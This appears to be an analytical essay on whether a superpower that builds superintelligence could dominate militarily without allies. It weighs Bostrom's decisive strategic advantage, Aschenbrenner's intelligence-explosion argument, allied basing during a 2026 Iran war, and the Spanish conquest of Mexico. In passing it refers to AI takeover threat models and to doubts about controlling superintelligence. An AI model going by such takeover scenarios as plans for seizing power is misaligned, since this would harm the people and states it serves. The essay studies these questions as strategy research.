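# Whether an AI-Enabled Leap in Military Power Could Let One Superpower Dominate Without Allies

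## The claim and the conditions it depends on

Some analysts argue that the first state to build superintelligence could become strong enough to dominate every other state. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly all cognitive work, including research and planning. A state that strong might not need allies. The United States, the usual example, now relies on its partners for bases, intelligence, troops, chips, money and diplomatic backing. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, wrote in 2026 that once it has superintelligence the United States "might be powerful enough to dominate without continued allied support".

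Davidson makes the remark in passing, in a post advising middle powers, which are states such as the United Kingdom, Japan or South Korea that have real economic or military weight but no frontier AI of their own. He worries that these allies will keep supplying chips in return for the best American AI, and that the United States will stop sharing it once it has superintelligence. Until then, in his account, the United States needs the allies to beat China, and he thinks it unclear which of the two countries will get superintelligence first. The claim therefore applies only after the United States has superintelligence, and heavy dependence beforehand is no evidence against it. Davidson hedges the claim, and he does not estimate what allies contribute or how the United States would replace it. The closest he comes to giving a reason is his picture of the default economic future, in which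 the United States produces perhaps 99 percent of world output. He has doubts about that picture too, because he thinks AI creates value only in combination with factories, physical labour and know-how, most of which lie outside the United States, so middle powers might keep a good share of the gains.

### From AI projects to states

The idea of a decisive AI lead owes most to *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. He called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to allow "complete world domination". In *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to the book, Katja Grace (2014) summarises the mechanism. In past technology races, the front-runner has typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next project, which is rarely enough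 to dominate anyone. But if AI progress accelerates steeply, a lead of a few months could separate a superintelligence from a far weaker system. The gap would narrow if ideas leaked or a government seized the leading project's gains.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to the same page, doubted that a small group would ever gain that kind of dominance. New technologies usually spread, because their owners do better by selling or leasing them than by hoarding them. He reckoned that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This objection is much weaker when the project belongs to a superpower. A country with a quarter of world output, which is roughly the American share at market exchange rates, would match everyone else combined if its output tripled and everyone else's stayed the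 same. Christiano's objection still applies to that last condition, because everyone else's output would also grow if the technology spread.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the state the main actor in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. He expects AGI to set off an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress accelerates because AI speeds up AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdoes people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than itself, which could then do the same.

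Aschenbrenner estimates how much the loop would speed up research in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, another chapter of the same work. A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers when he wrote. With AGI it could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million, soon at ten times human speed or more. He considers the most important bottleneck to be that they would all have to share the same chips for their experiments, so he claims only a tenfold speed-up from about a million times more research effort. That would still fit a decade of improvement in algorithms into one year, a gain in efficiency of about 100,000-fold at the pace he measured. He also allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he guesses would cause a delay of a couple of years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility of a longer delay, in which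 superintelligence develops slowly after AGI and gives states and societies time to adapt.

Some definitions of superintelligence are more demanding than others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defines it as AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant domains, while some experts mean a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. But all of these definitions are about cognitive performance, so a state could have an AI that meets any of them without having any more ships or other weapons.

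Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would lead to military power in two steps. First, superintelligent systems would complete decades of military research in a few years. Then an industrial explosion would follow, in which AI-directed robots and factories build more robots and factories, so that physical output grows ever faster. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also expect research to speed up greatly, with a century of technological progress in a decade. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is quick. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow progress, but he writes as though neither will matter much.

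*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of arguments the dominance doctrine. Its holders believe that once AI does most of the work of improving AI, any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen, so even a small lead becomes permanent. The paper contrasts this with a "replacement doctrine", whose holders expect AI to take over much human work, possibly nearly all of it, without giving any one actor weapons that prevail over all others. The dispute is therefore not only about when AGI will arrive, since a person can expect it soon and still think that no state will dominate.

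Aschenbrenner wants a US-led alliance of democracies to hold the lead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the same year of a coalition of democracies with robust military superiority. Davidson asks whether, given the power both writers expect such an alliance to have, its strongest member would still need the others.

### Three degrees of dominance

"Dominate" can mean at least three things. Defeating another state means destroying or disabling its armed forces. Coercing it means getting its government to do something it would otherwise refuse. Ruling it means maintaining control of its territory and people despite any remaining resistance. Coercion does not always require defeat or follow from it, since a government may give in to a threat before any fighting starts, or refuse the victor's terms after its forces are beaten.

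Recent American wars show that a country can achieve one of the three without the others. Mateusz, who wrote on the subject for Convergence Analysis in 2025, points out that the United States was by every measure stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and counts all three interventions as abject failures. That judgment is slightly too broad, because American forces and their partners brought down the governments of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 within weeks. The trouble came when they tried to control the countries afterwards. Vietnam was largely a failure of coercion, since years of bombing did not persuade the North to give up the war.

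Mateusz's other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants, at most a few hundred people with stone-age technology, have violently turned away every attempt at contact. This is weaker evidence because, as he half admits, outsiders have little to gain there and have refrained from forcing their way in mainly for moral reasons.

The best evidence on coercion comes from states without nuclear weapons that faced a nuclear-armed opponent. Paul Avey, in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Monopoly*, explains why such states sometimes go ahead with a confrontation. The weaker side looks for actions that its opponent would rather tolerate than punish with nuclear weapons. It guesses where the opponent's red line lies and gambles on not crossing it. A superintelligent arsenal might leave less room for that gamble, because a drone that disables one ministry is much easier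 to use than a bomb that destroys a city. How much less would depend on how selective the new weapons were.

The technical terms in this debate correspond to different degrees of dominance. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage covers all three, since complete world domination must include ruling anyone the dominant actor wants to rule. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the same term for the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. This sounds more like permanent coercion, and the paper adds that it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage will be possible. Any such advantage is also relative to its time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. By the same logic, an arsenal that would dominate today's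 armies might not dominate those of five years from now.

A decisive military advantage is a narrower concept. It means a military lead so large that states without it cannot resist by force, even through nuclear retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) builds its analysis on this term. A state with such a lead could often coerce others but might not be able to rule them, for the reasons seen in Iraq and Afghanistan.

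*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage by whether nuclear deterrence still holds. At the lower level, called subnuclear dominance, it does, but a state could still project power widely and subdue its adversaries. Weapons that might provide this advantage include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic-pulse devices and next-generation drones. The state could defeat and coerce countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector, but it could pressure nuclear powers only up to the point where they would turn to their nuclear weapons. The higher level is a strategic monopoly, which would also upend the nuclear balance and let the state that held it decide its rivals' fate. This is very close to what Bostrom meant, though he based the idea on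 a gap between projects rather than on particular weapons.

Davidson does not say which of these he has in mind. At one point he refers to "total global dominance", which suggests a strategic monopoly. But he also advises middle powers to keep the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack, which would be of little use against a state that could disarm them at will. Both passages make sense if he treats subnuclear dominance as likely enough to plan for and a strategic monopoly as an open possibility.

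### Being able to, and choosing to

Bostrom distinguished whether a project would gain the advantage from whether it would then use it to form a singleton, his word for a single decision-making agency at the top of the world. Later writers often merge these two questions. The standard example of an advantage that was not used this way is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article that draws on Bostrom's chapter, recounts that people as far apart as the socialist philosopher Bertrand Russell and the right-wing mathematician John von Neumann argued for a preventive nuclear war on the Soviet Union. The American government did not start one. Bombing twenty cities would have done enormous moral and human harm, the public might not have accepted it, and states seldom risk everything they have to gain more.

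It is also unclear whether the United States could have won such a war. Lumifer, a commenter on Katja Grace's page, noted that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might only have led it to send its army across the rest of Europe. Because the American advantage may not have been decisive, the episode is poor evidence that a state with a decisive advantage will hold back. It is better evidence that the harm and expense of a war affect the decision, and a new technology could change both. *Superintelligent takeover* describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country without killing anyone, and most of the reasons for restraint in 1946 would not apply to it.

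An advantage can matter even if its owner never uses it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* claims that a decisive advantage could move international relations from anarchy, which political scientists define as a system with no authority above states, to hierarchy. Governments that knew they would lose a war would adjust their policies without waiting for one. In his more hopeful moments, Davidson supposes that seizing control of other nations is not an important American goal. That is a judgement about intentions, and someone can accept it while still believing that the United States will gain the power to seize control.

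Needing no allies is also different from wanting none. The test is whether the outcome would change if the allies withheld their help. A dominant United States might keep all its alliances because they are inexpensive, make its actions look more legitimate, or stop its old partners from arming somebody else. So neither the survival of an alliance after superintelligence nor its end in a quarrel would show whether Davidson is right. Allies that stay at home also differ from allies that change sides. A partner that stops sending chips takes away its own contribution, but one that sells chip-making equipment to China instead, as Davidson suggests middle powers should be willing to threaten, also strengthens the rival. A state could be strong enough to dominate without its allies' help, but not if they also helped its rival.

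### What would have to be true

*The Manhattan Trap* contains the clearest published list of requirements for a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose a race to superintelligence, accept for the sake of argument its supporters' premise that the winner would dominate. They ask what would have to be true for that to happen, and argue that the same assumptions make the race extremely dangerous. They do not claim that the conditions will be met.

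The claim depends on superintelligence bringing a rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. A gradual rise could also let one state dominate, but only if that state kept developing the technology unimpeded, which Katzke and Futerman think is unlikely. Dominance requires an advantage over other states, and they argue that if capability rises slowly, those states will start their own projects and keep rough parity. They expect a similar outcome if AI spreads through many economies at once, as technology did in the Industrial Revolution. Even with AGI, the state that gains most might be the one that spreads it fastest through its economy, regardless of who built it first.

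The claim also requires that no one intervene beforehand. If other states can see early on that a project will end in their defeat, they can attack or coerce its owner while they still have the means. This condition is hard to reconcile with the others, because Katzke and Futerman also think a project of the necessary size would be almost impossible to hide. The leap must be so fast that rivals cannot respond after noticing it and before being defeated. Superintelligence must also undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to threaten credible retaliation. Aschenbrenner thinks it would, but many people who study nuclear forces do not take that for granted.

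These requirements are all about rivals. They leave out what the leader's friends do for it, and Katzke and Futerman in fact expect the United States to develop superintelligence in collaboration with allies. A claim about dominating alone needs more. Put as conditions on the leading state, the full argument comes to this:

1. One state gains a large lead in AI over every rival, including the other superpower.
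2. Its own forces can do what allied forces and bases now do for it.
3. It completes its military buildup before other states catch up.
4. It can go on obtaining the foreign inputs it needs, or can replace them at home.
5. Nuclear deterrents fail, or the leading state leaves them alone.
6. Nobody stops it first.

Only the second and fourth conditions concern allies directly. The fifth is looser than its counterpart in *The Manhattan Trap*, because a state content with subnuclear dominance can leave other countries' nuclear forces in place. All six rest on the assumption that the state that builds superintelligence can keep it under control, which Amadori and colleagues identify as central to the dominance doctrine. If that state cannot control it, no state dominates, whether or not it has allies.

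The six conditions are not independent. If they were, and each had an 80 percent chance, all six would hold about a quarter of the time, which is why a long list of conditions tends to make any conclusion look improbable. A very fast intelligence explosion would make a large lead, a completed buildup and a late reaction by rivals all more likely, and a slow one would make all three less likely. An industrial explosion at home would help with both the forces and the inputs. Some conditions also make others less likely, since a buildup big enough to replace every ally is hard to miss and gives rivals more reason to act.

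If China is the leader, the same conditions apply, but the difficulties are different. China has few allied bases to replace, so to meet the second condition it would have to build a global reach it has never had. On inputs, Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China had a fair chance of making enough usable AI chips at home within a few years. He also thought it could add more electricity generation than the United States, since in a decade it had added about as much capacity as the United States has in total.

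How many of the six conditions matter depends on the degree of dominance. Suppose the leader faces a country of fifty million people across an ocean, with a capable army but no nuclear weapons, nuclear-armed protector or frontier AI. To defeat that country's forces, the leader needs a real lead, weapons that can reach the country without using a neighbour's airfields, and enough of them for one campaign. It would not have to overcome nuclear deterrence, and a stockpile might be enough even if foreign suppliers had cut it off. To coerce the government, the leader needs a threat that outweighs what it is demanding, so it might win a trade concession but fail to make the country give up its independence. To rule the country, it needs a presence in every town for years. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of AI-controlled police robots, but he describes a dictator using them at home. Until factories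 can build that many, the leader would need people to do the job, either its own or someone else's.

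## What allies give a superpower's armed forces

Most of what allies do for American forces happens away from the fighting. They share intelligence and let American forces use their runways, harbours and airspace. Some also send their own forces, and allied approval makes a war easier to defend legally and politically. A state that wanted to dominate alone would have to replace all of this or manage without it.

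### How the support works

A base abroad holds fuel, bombs, spare parts and mechanics, so aircraft can land, reload and leave again without going home. Some bases do several jobs. Diego Garcia, a British-controlled island in the Indian Ocean, has a large airfield, a port for nuclear submarines, and a lagoon that shelters cargo ships holding military equipment ready for a crisis, according to TWZ's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role*. In Europe the United States has about 40 bases and 80,000 personnel, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in Hvylya's *Trump calls Europe cowards*.

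The host country keeps a say in what happens on its territory. American forces need British consent before they attack another country from British soil (Business Standard, *British PM refuses to let US use Diego Garcia base*). In March 2026, a British defence minister told Parliament that the government considers such requests case by case (Parallel Parliament, *Iran*, 2026). American planners therefore cannot assume that having aircraft at a base means they may use it in a particular war.

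Overflight rights let aircraft cross a country's airspace. Without them, aircraft have to fly around it, which takes longer and burns more fuel. Tanker aircraft can refuel others in mid-air, but they need runways too, and the further they fly to the meeting point, the less fuel they have left to give. ItaMilRadar, a site that tracks military flights, reported that more than a hundred tankers passed through European bases during the American air campaign against Iran in 2026 (*European bases enabled the US air campaign against Iran*, 2026).

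Allied intelligence agencies supply intercepted messages, reports from agents and a second opinion on American analysts' judgments. The closest intelligence-sharing arrangement is the Five Eyes, which links the United States with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Allies also provide sites for radars, most of which cannot detect objects far past the horizon when based on the ground. Radars in Greenland and northern England can detect missiles before a radar in America would. Other allied sites relay orders. In the war with Iran, for example, American forces directed attack drones from Ramstein, an air base in Germany.

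Allied combat forces can fight beside American units or free them for other work by taking over jobs such as guarding a city against drones.

Diplomatic and legal cover affects whether a government will offer the other kinds of help. Geopolitical Monitor compares two air campaigns against Libya. In 1986 France, Spain and Italy refused overflight and the use of their bases, and Britain was the only European ally to let American bombers take off from its territory. In 2011 the UN Security Council authorised the operation, and Aviano air base in Italy became one of its main launch points. The mandate gave hesitant governments a justification to show their voters and lawyers, but it cannot explain the whole difference, since France and Britain had themselves pushed for the intervention.

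### Why distance makes access valuable

In June 2025 American B-2 stealth bombers flew from Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri to Iran, bombed its nuclear sites and flew home. A superpower can already strike almost anywhere from its own territory. But as TWZ points out, that operation lasted one night. A campaign of weeks depends on how often each aircraft can return to strike again.

Bases on allied territory can let the same bombers fly more often by putting them closer to their targets. According to TWZ, Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri is about 6,500 miles from Iran's western border. RAF Fairford, an airfield in western England with facilities for heavy bombers, is about 2,500 miles from that border, and Diego Garcia is about 2,300 miles from the eastern one. Suppose twelve bombers fly straight to the western border and back at 500 miles an hour, and each needs 14 hours on the ground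 between flights. From Fairford, the round trip takes 10 hours, so each bomber can fly one sortie every 24 hours and the force can fly 84 a week. From Whiteman, the round trip takes 26 hours, so each bomber can fly one sortie every 40 hours and the force can fly about 50 a week.

This comparison overstates Whiteman's sortie rate, because an aircraft that has flown for longer usually needs more maintenance. If every hour in the air requires 1.4 hours on the ground, the Whiteman force can fly only about 32 sorties a week, while the Fairford figures stay the same. To match Fairford's 84, the air force would need 20 bombers at Whiteman under the earlier assumption and 31 under this one. Real missions would take longer from either base, since targets lie beyond the border and routes are seldom straight.

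Bases abroad also reduce the need for refuelling. A B-2 can fly nearly 7,000 miles without refuelling, which is enough for the 5,000-mile round trip from Fairford. The 13,000-mile round trip from Whiteman would require at least one refuelling and in practice several. Few fighters can attack anything much more than 800 miles from their runway without a tanker, so they need either a base in the region or an aircraft carrier.

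Bombs, fuel and vehicles must also reach the war. Ships carry most heavy cargo and need a port where they can unload it. Transport aircraft are faster, but ItaMilRadar argues that those flying from the United States could not have kept up the pace of the Iran campaign without places to stop on the way.

Artificial intelligence would remove some of these disadvantages. An uncrewed bomber has no pilots to get tired, and better planning might shorten its time on the ground, but it would still have to fly the same distance and use most of the same fuel. The penalty in this example is a factor of two or three, which a country could make up with more aircraft if it could build them cheaply enough. An industrial explosion could therefore solve the problem of distance, at least for bombing. Controlling territory far from home would be harder, because it requires steady supplies to the same place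 for years.

### Posen and Beckley on the need for allies

Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains how these pieces add up to global power in *Command of the Commons* (2003). The commons are the sea, space and the air above about 15,000 feet. To command them, in his sense, the United States must get far more military use out of them than anyone else, be able to credibly threaten to deny them to others, and be sure of winning if another state contested them. Posen attributes this command partly to the country's own resources. It produced 23 percent of world output when he wrote, and few rivals could afford comparable submarines and satellites.

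But the system also depended on what he called the infrastructure of command, which included bases in about three dozen foreign countries and territories that served as stepping stones. The official list behind that count omitted Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. In the 1990s the United States stored equipment for ten brigades in Asia, Europe and the Persian Gulf, so that in a crisis troops could fly to an airfield near a port and collect vehicles already there. It used perhaps five brigades' worth when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

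Posen's own account of that invasion limits the conclusion. Turkey refused to let American troops attack Iraq from its territory, but the United States could do without the northern front it had wanted because it had built up enough bases around the Gulf since 1991. So it needed allies in the region, but it could do without any one of them as long as the others agreed. Posen also wrote that command of the commons did not extend to "contested zones", where weaker opponents could still fight American forces with some hope of success.

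Michael Beckley, another political scientist, thinks the United States will need its partners less. In *Rogue Superpower* (2020) he warned readers not to expect the country to resume leading a liberal order after Donald Trump left office, because he thought ageing populations and automation would make Americans "feel less dependent on foreign partners than they have in generations". According to a Carleton University summary of his argument for students (2025), Europe and China will lose economic and military weight as they age, while the United States will be the only major economy with a growing working-age population. The summary adds that automation will reduce America's need for foreign labour and supply chains.

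In *The Age of American Unilateralism* (2025), Beckley described the United States in Trump's second term as neither internationalist nor isolationist, but "aggressive, powerful, and increasingly out for itself". He has written that the United States is going rogue partly "because it can", since American firms supply half the world's venture capital and earn more than half of global profits in high-tech industries. He concedes that the country still relies on China for rare earths and some other industrial inputs.

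Little of this conflicts with Posen. Beckley is writing about whether Americans will prosper without partners and whether they will want them, and automating American factories does not shorten the flight to Iran. Ageing allies will have fewer young people and so fewer soldiers to send, but they can still provide runways. Beckley explains well why a president might risk offending allies, and the war with Iran shows the consequences of one president doing so.

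### The refusals of 2026

In February 2026, Britain refused to let the United States use the bases at Diego Garcia and Fairford for a pre-emptive strike on Iran. British officials feared that the strike would be unlawful, and that international law would treat a state that knowingly supported it the same as the attacker. Ynet's *UK blocks US from using Diego Garcia base for potential strike* also mentions fear of Iranian retaliation. The United States and Israel attacked anyway on 28 February.

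Britain maintained its full refusal for one day. Iran fired missiles and drones at states across the region, many of which had played no part in the attack. On 1 March the prime minister, Keir Starmer, let the United States use the bases to destroy Iranian missiles before launch. On 20 March his government extended the permission to missile sites that threatened shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). In *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026), Starmer told Parliament that nobody could shoot down every missile in flight and that the Americans had the means to hit them on the ground. His successor, Andy Burnham, kept the policy in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*.

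Britain never reversed its refusal to support offensive strikes, although these can be hard to tell apart from defensive ones. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) questioned whether the British position separated lawful self-defence from an unlawful war. The limit may still have had some effect. Christoph Bergs, an airpower researcher commenting in RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026), expected it to keep the number of sorties from Britain modest. According to NDTV's *Trump finds he needs Europe now that he's waging war in Iran*, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained that Britain had not granted access from the first day and said the extra bases would help increase the bombardment.

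Spain went further and barred American forces from using the jointly operated bases at Rota and Morón for the war. On 30 March its defence minister confirmed that it had also closed its airspace to aircraft involved in the war, according to Naishadham (2026) in *Spain says it has closed its airspace to U.S. planes*. Spain rejected every flight plan connected with the operation, including those for tankers. According to AVweb's *Spain Bars U.S. Iran-Related Military Flights From Its Airspace*, bombers from Fairford were likely to fly further west over the Atlantic or cross France instead. Dawn's *Spain shuts airspace for US planes involved in Iran war* cited a report in the newspaper El País that the refusal had "complicated" American operations by forcing bombers to change routes and logistics.

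Spain could do this only because the United States chose to respect its decision. Posen reckoned that few countries could keep American warplanes out of their airspace above 15,000 feet, but Spain did not have to keep them out by force. Trump threatened to cut off trade, but the ban was still in force in July, according to a Reuters report relayed by Al-Manar (2026), a Lebanese broadcaster. Altman and Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* that the United States was nevertheless expanding the space for B-52 bombers at Morón in August. The United States would have little reason to invest there unless it thought it might use the base in a later war.

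Other European states set narrower limits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fighting Without Friends* lists Austria, France, Greece, Italy and Switzerland as countries that restricted overflights. France refused passage to Israeli aircraft carrying American weapons, according to sources quoted by Al-Monitor (2026). Italy turned American bombers away from Sigonella, a base in Sicily, in late March because the Americans had included it in a flight plan without asking first, according to Army Recognition's *Italy stops US bombers from landing at Sicily base* (2026). But the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces still used bases in France, Greece and Italy, among other countries, to fuel, arm or launch bombers, drones and ships for the campaign.

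The intelligence dispute was over a different operation, the American strikes in the Caribbean. British and Canadian officers considered these strikes illegal attacks on civilians, so they stopped sharing some intelligence with the United States or attached caveats to it. A caveat limits how the recipient may use the information, for example by ruling out its use in choosing targets. The Council on Foreign Relations reports this briefly and does not describe what the Americans lost. It argues that they will trust their own assessments less when partners hold back, because they will have fewer ways to check them.

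### What partial refusal cost

The refusals did not stop the war. In *When Refusal Doesn't Matter* (2026), Bo Ram Kwon argues that the campaign disproved the belief that an ally could halt an American war by withholding its bases. A week into the fighting, the Washington Examiner's *Europe favors tepid response to Trump's Iran operation* (2026) judged that European involvement was unlikely to decide the outcome. Kwon is right on the narrow point that the United States could begin and continue a war against its allies' wishes.

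The United States was never close to fighting the Iran war alone. Israel attacked with it from the first day, and American forces operated from bases in the Gulf states and Jordan. Even the governments that objected to the war helped to contain its effects. Axios' *Trump attacks allies, signals Iran war may end without opening Hormuz* (2026) reported that British and French forces helped Gulf states intercept Iranian drones and missiles. Britain sent a warship to Cyprus, four more jets to Qatar, and air defences to Bahrain, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. It also voted for a Security Council resolution, proposed by the Gulf states, that demanded an end to Iran's attacks on its Arab neighbours. The war was therefore a test of losing some allied support while keeping most of it.

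The identifiable effects of the European refusals were longer routes, a late start from British bases and restrictions on what bombers there could attack. Nobody has shown that full European cooperation would have produced a victory. By 16 October the war had cost an estimated $47.1 billion, plus at least $5 billion in damage to bases, according to Al Majalla's *Could the US pull its forces from the Gulf?* (2026). But those totals cover the whole conflict, and most of the spending would have occurred with or without Spain's help.

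Using bases abroad also exposed American forces to attack. *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War* (Turse, 2026) reported that Iran had attacked more than 15 bases across the Middle East, and that the official American toll in early October was 19 dead and close to 900 wounded. Distance gave some protection. Iran launched two missiles towards Diego Garcia in March, and neither got close, according to a British minister's statement (Parallel Parliament, 2026). But drones can be launched from much nearer their target. On 4 October the Pentagon sent 12 B-1 bombers home from Fairford because it feared an Iranian-backed drone attack. Britain had not withdrawn permission to use the base, but the threat left the bombers with as far to fly as if it had.

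Small Wars Journal (2026) concludes that cheap drones and constant surveillance increasingly make fixed bases a liability. The Cato Institute's *Withdrawing from Overseas Bases*, which counts about 800 American bases in more than 70 countries, had already argued that most of the reasons for them were out of date. After the attacks, David Petraeus, a former commander of American forces in the Middle East, called the bases in the region "no longer viable", according to Al Majalla. Later proposals include using smaller, more scattered sites or moving west to Israel. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, a think tank, would close the bases in five Gulf states but keep arrangements for access and rotating deployments. All of these plans depend on a foreign government's consent. Frank McKenzie, another former commander, favours Israel partly because he expects it to impose the fewest restrictions,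 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Rising U.S. casualties in the Iran war should force a rethink*.

Host countries also gained some influence over the war. On 9 November Trump announced that he would hold off on new strikes after appeals from the Gulf states, according to Khaleej Times' *What Trump's decision to halt attacks but maintain Iran blockade means* (2026). *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts* (Alashray, 2026) reported that by 18 November the United States had struck Qeshm Island in the Strait of Hormuz, and Gulf countries were intercepting missiles and drones from Iran and its Houthi allies. The Gulf states could delay new American strikes for about a week, probably longer than a country with no bases to offer could have.

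Gulf states were also looking for protection elsewhere. *Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (Nakhoul, 2026) reported that confidence in American protection was already badly shaken in June. *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar et al., 2026) reported that Saudi Arabia and Qatar had signed a defence pact by early December.

The value of access to foreign bases also depends on who is fighting and where. Taiwan is about 100 miles from the Chinese coast and more than 6,000 from California. In a war there, Chinese aircraft could fly from bases in China, while American aircraft would depend heavily on bases in Japan. China would have a similar need for foreign bases only if it tried to dominate countries far from Asia.

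A superintelligent state could build its own version of much of this support. Another government's consent is the part it could not manufacture.

| Kind of support | Could AI or autonomous systems replace it? | What the state would have to build |
|---|---|---|
| Bases and ports | Largely for air strikes; much less for long operations on land | Two or three times as many long-range bombers or drones, and ships that can repair, rearm and refuel them at sea |
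| Overflight | No, though aircraft can go round or cross without permission | Longer-range aircraft, and missiles that pass above national airspace |
| Refuelling | Yes, if uncrewed tankers work reliably at scale | A large tanker fleet, with runways on home territory or at sea |
| Intelligence and sensor sites | Mostly for images and signals; less for human sources and independent checks | More satellites with links between them, undersea sensors, and its own networks of agents |
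| Combat forces | Partly for strikes and air defence; least for controlling a population | Large numbers of drones and interceptors, and ground robots that can work among civilians |
| Diplomatic and legal cover | No | Nothing it could build would serve; it would have to persuade other governments or accept the cost of acting without them |

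## Past military leaps and the partners they still needed

People who expect superintelligence to bring dominance often cite cases in which one side had far better weapons, such as the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and the Gulf War of 1991. The stronger side had partners in all three, so these cases also give some idea of how far a large military lead reduces the need for partners.

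### The Spanish and their allies in Mexico

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, which would make it more than a new weapon. The only state to have it, they write, "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Steel, horses and gunpowder gave the Spaniards an advantage over an empire of several million people, but nearly all of the soldiers who took the Aztec capital were the Spaniards' native allies.

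Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who studied the conquest as a precedent for an AI takeover. Cortés reached the island capital of Tenochtitlan, home to more than 200,000 people, and took the emperor hostage. In mid-1520 the city rose against him. He had just absorbed the survivors of a second Spanish force, twice the size of his own, but had to fight his way out at night with heavy losses.

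When Cortés returned to besiege Tenochtitlán in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Spaniards therefore made up between 0.5 and 1.2 percent of the army. Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) puts their share below 1 percent. In a comment below the transcript of a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo put the native share at 98 percent, which would leave 2 percent for the Spaniards.

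The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had stayed outside the Aztec empire for decades. The Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the terrain and of local ways of fighting, food, and a refuge after the Spanish retreated from the capital, according to the archaeologist David Carballo in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). He thinks the invasion would have been impossible without native allies. The historian Stefan Rinke agrees that Cortés could not have stormed Tenochtitlan without them, according to Library Journal's review of his book, *Conquistadors and Aztecs*.

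Camilla Townsend, a historian of the Aztecs, gives technology more credit. In a 2003 article reproduced on the website Hall of Maat, she accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed by greater numbers if they had fought alone. But she thinks Cortés or some later expedition was bound to win, because Spanish technology kept the allies loyal. On open ground the Spaniards were nearly invincible. In the campaign after the retreat, they fought many battles over several weeks before Cortés reported the first death among his men. The Tlaxcalans had fought him when he arrived. After he burnt more than ten of their villages, they sued for peace and joined him.

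The siege supports her view that the allies stayed because they expected the Spaniards to win. In late June 1521 the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards in one battle and captured another 68, whom they executed on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of native allies then went home. They came back in July, once the defenders had retreated into one district of the city.

Kokotajlo gives the equipment less credit. He points out that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He also doubts that 500 local warriors with the same weapons and training could have taken over Mexico. He guesses that the Spaniards' greater experience of making and breaking alliances with strangers explains the rest of their success.

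### How much smallpox explains

The Spanish force that had come to arrest Cortés brought smallpox to the Mexican coast in the spring of 1520, and the disease reached Tenochtitlan that autumn. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) puts the deaths at 5 to 8 million. The medical review *Emergence of epidemic diseases* calls the outbreak "the pivotal factor" in the Spanish victory. The historian Francis Brooks, by contrast, considered it a mild attack of the kind common in Europe.

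In *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (1994), Robert McCaa checked Brooks's case against a wide range of Spanish and native records and rejected it. He thinks the epidemic killed fewer than half the population but several times the share that smallpox killed in Europe. Almost everyone in Spain caught smallpox as a child, so it rarely struck adults, but in Mexico it struck all ages at once and left too few healthy people to fetch water and food for the sick.

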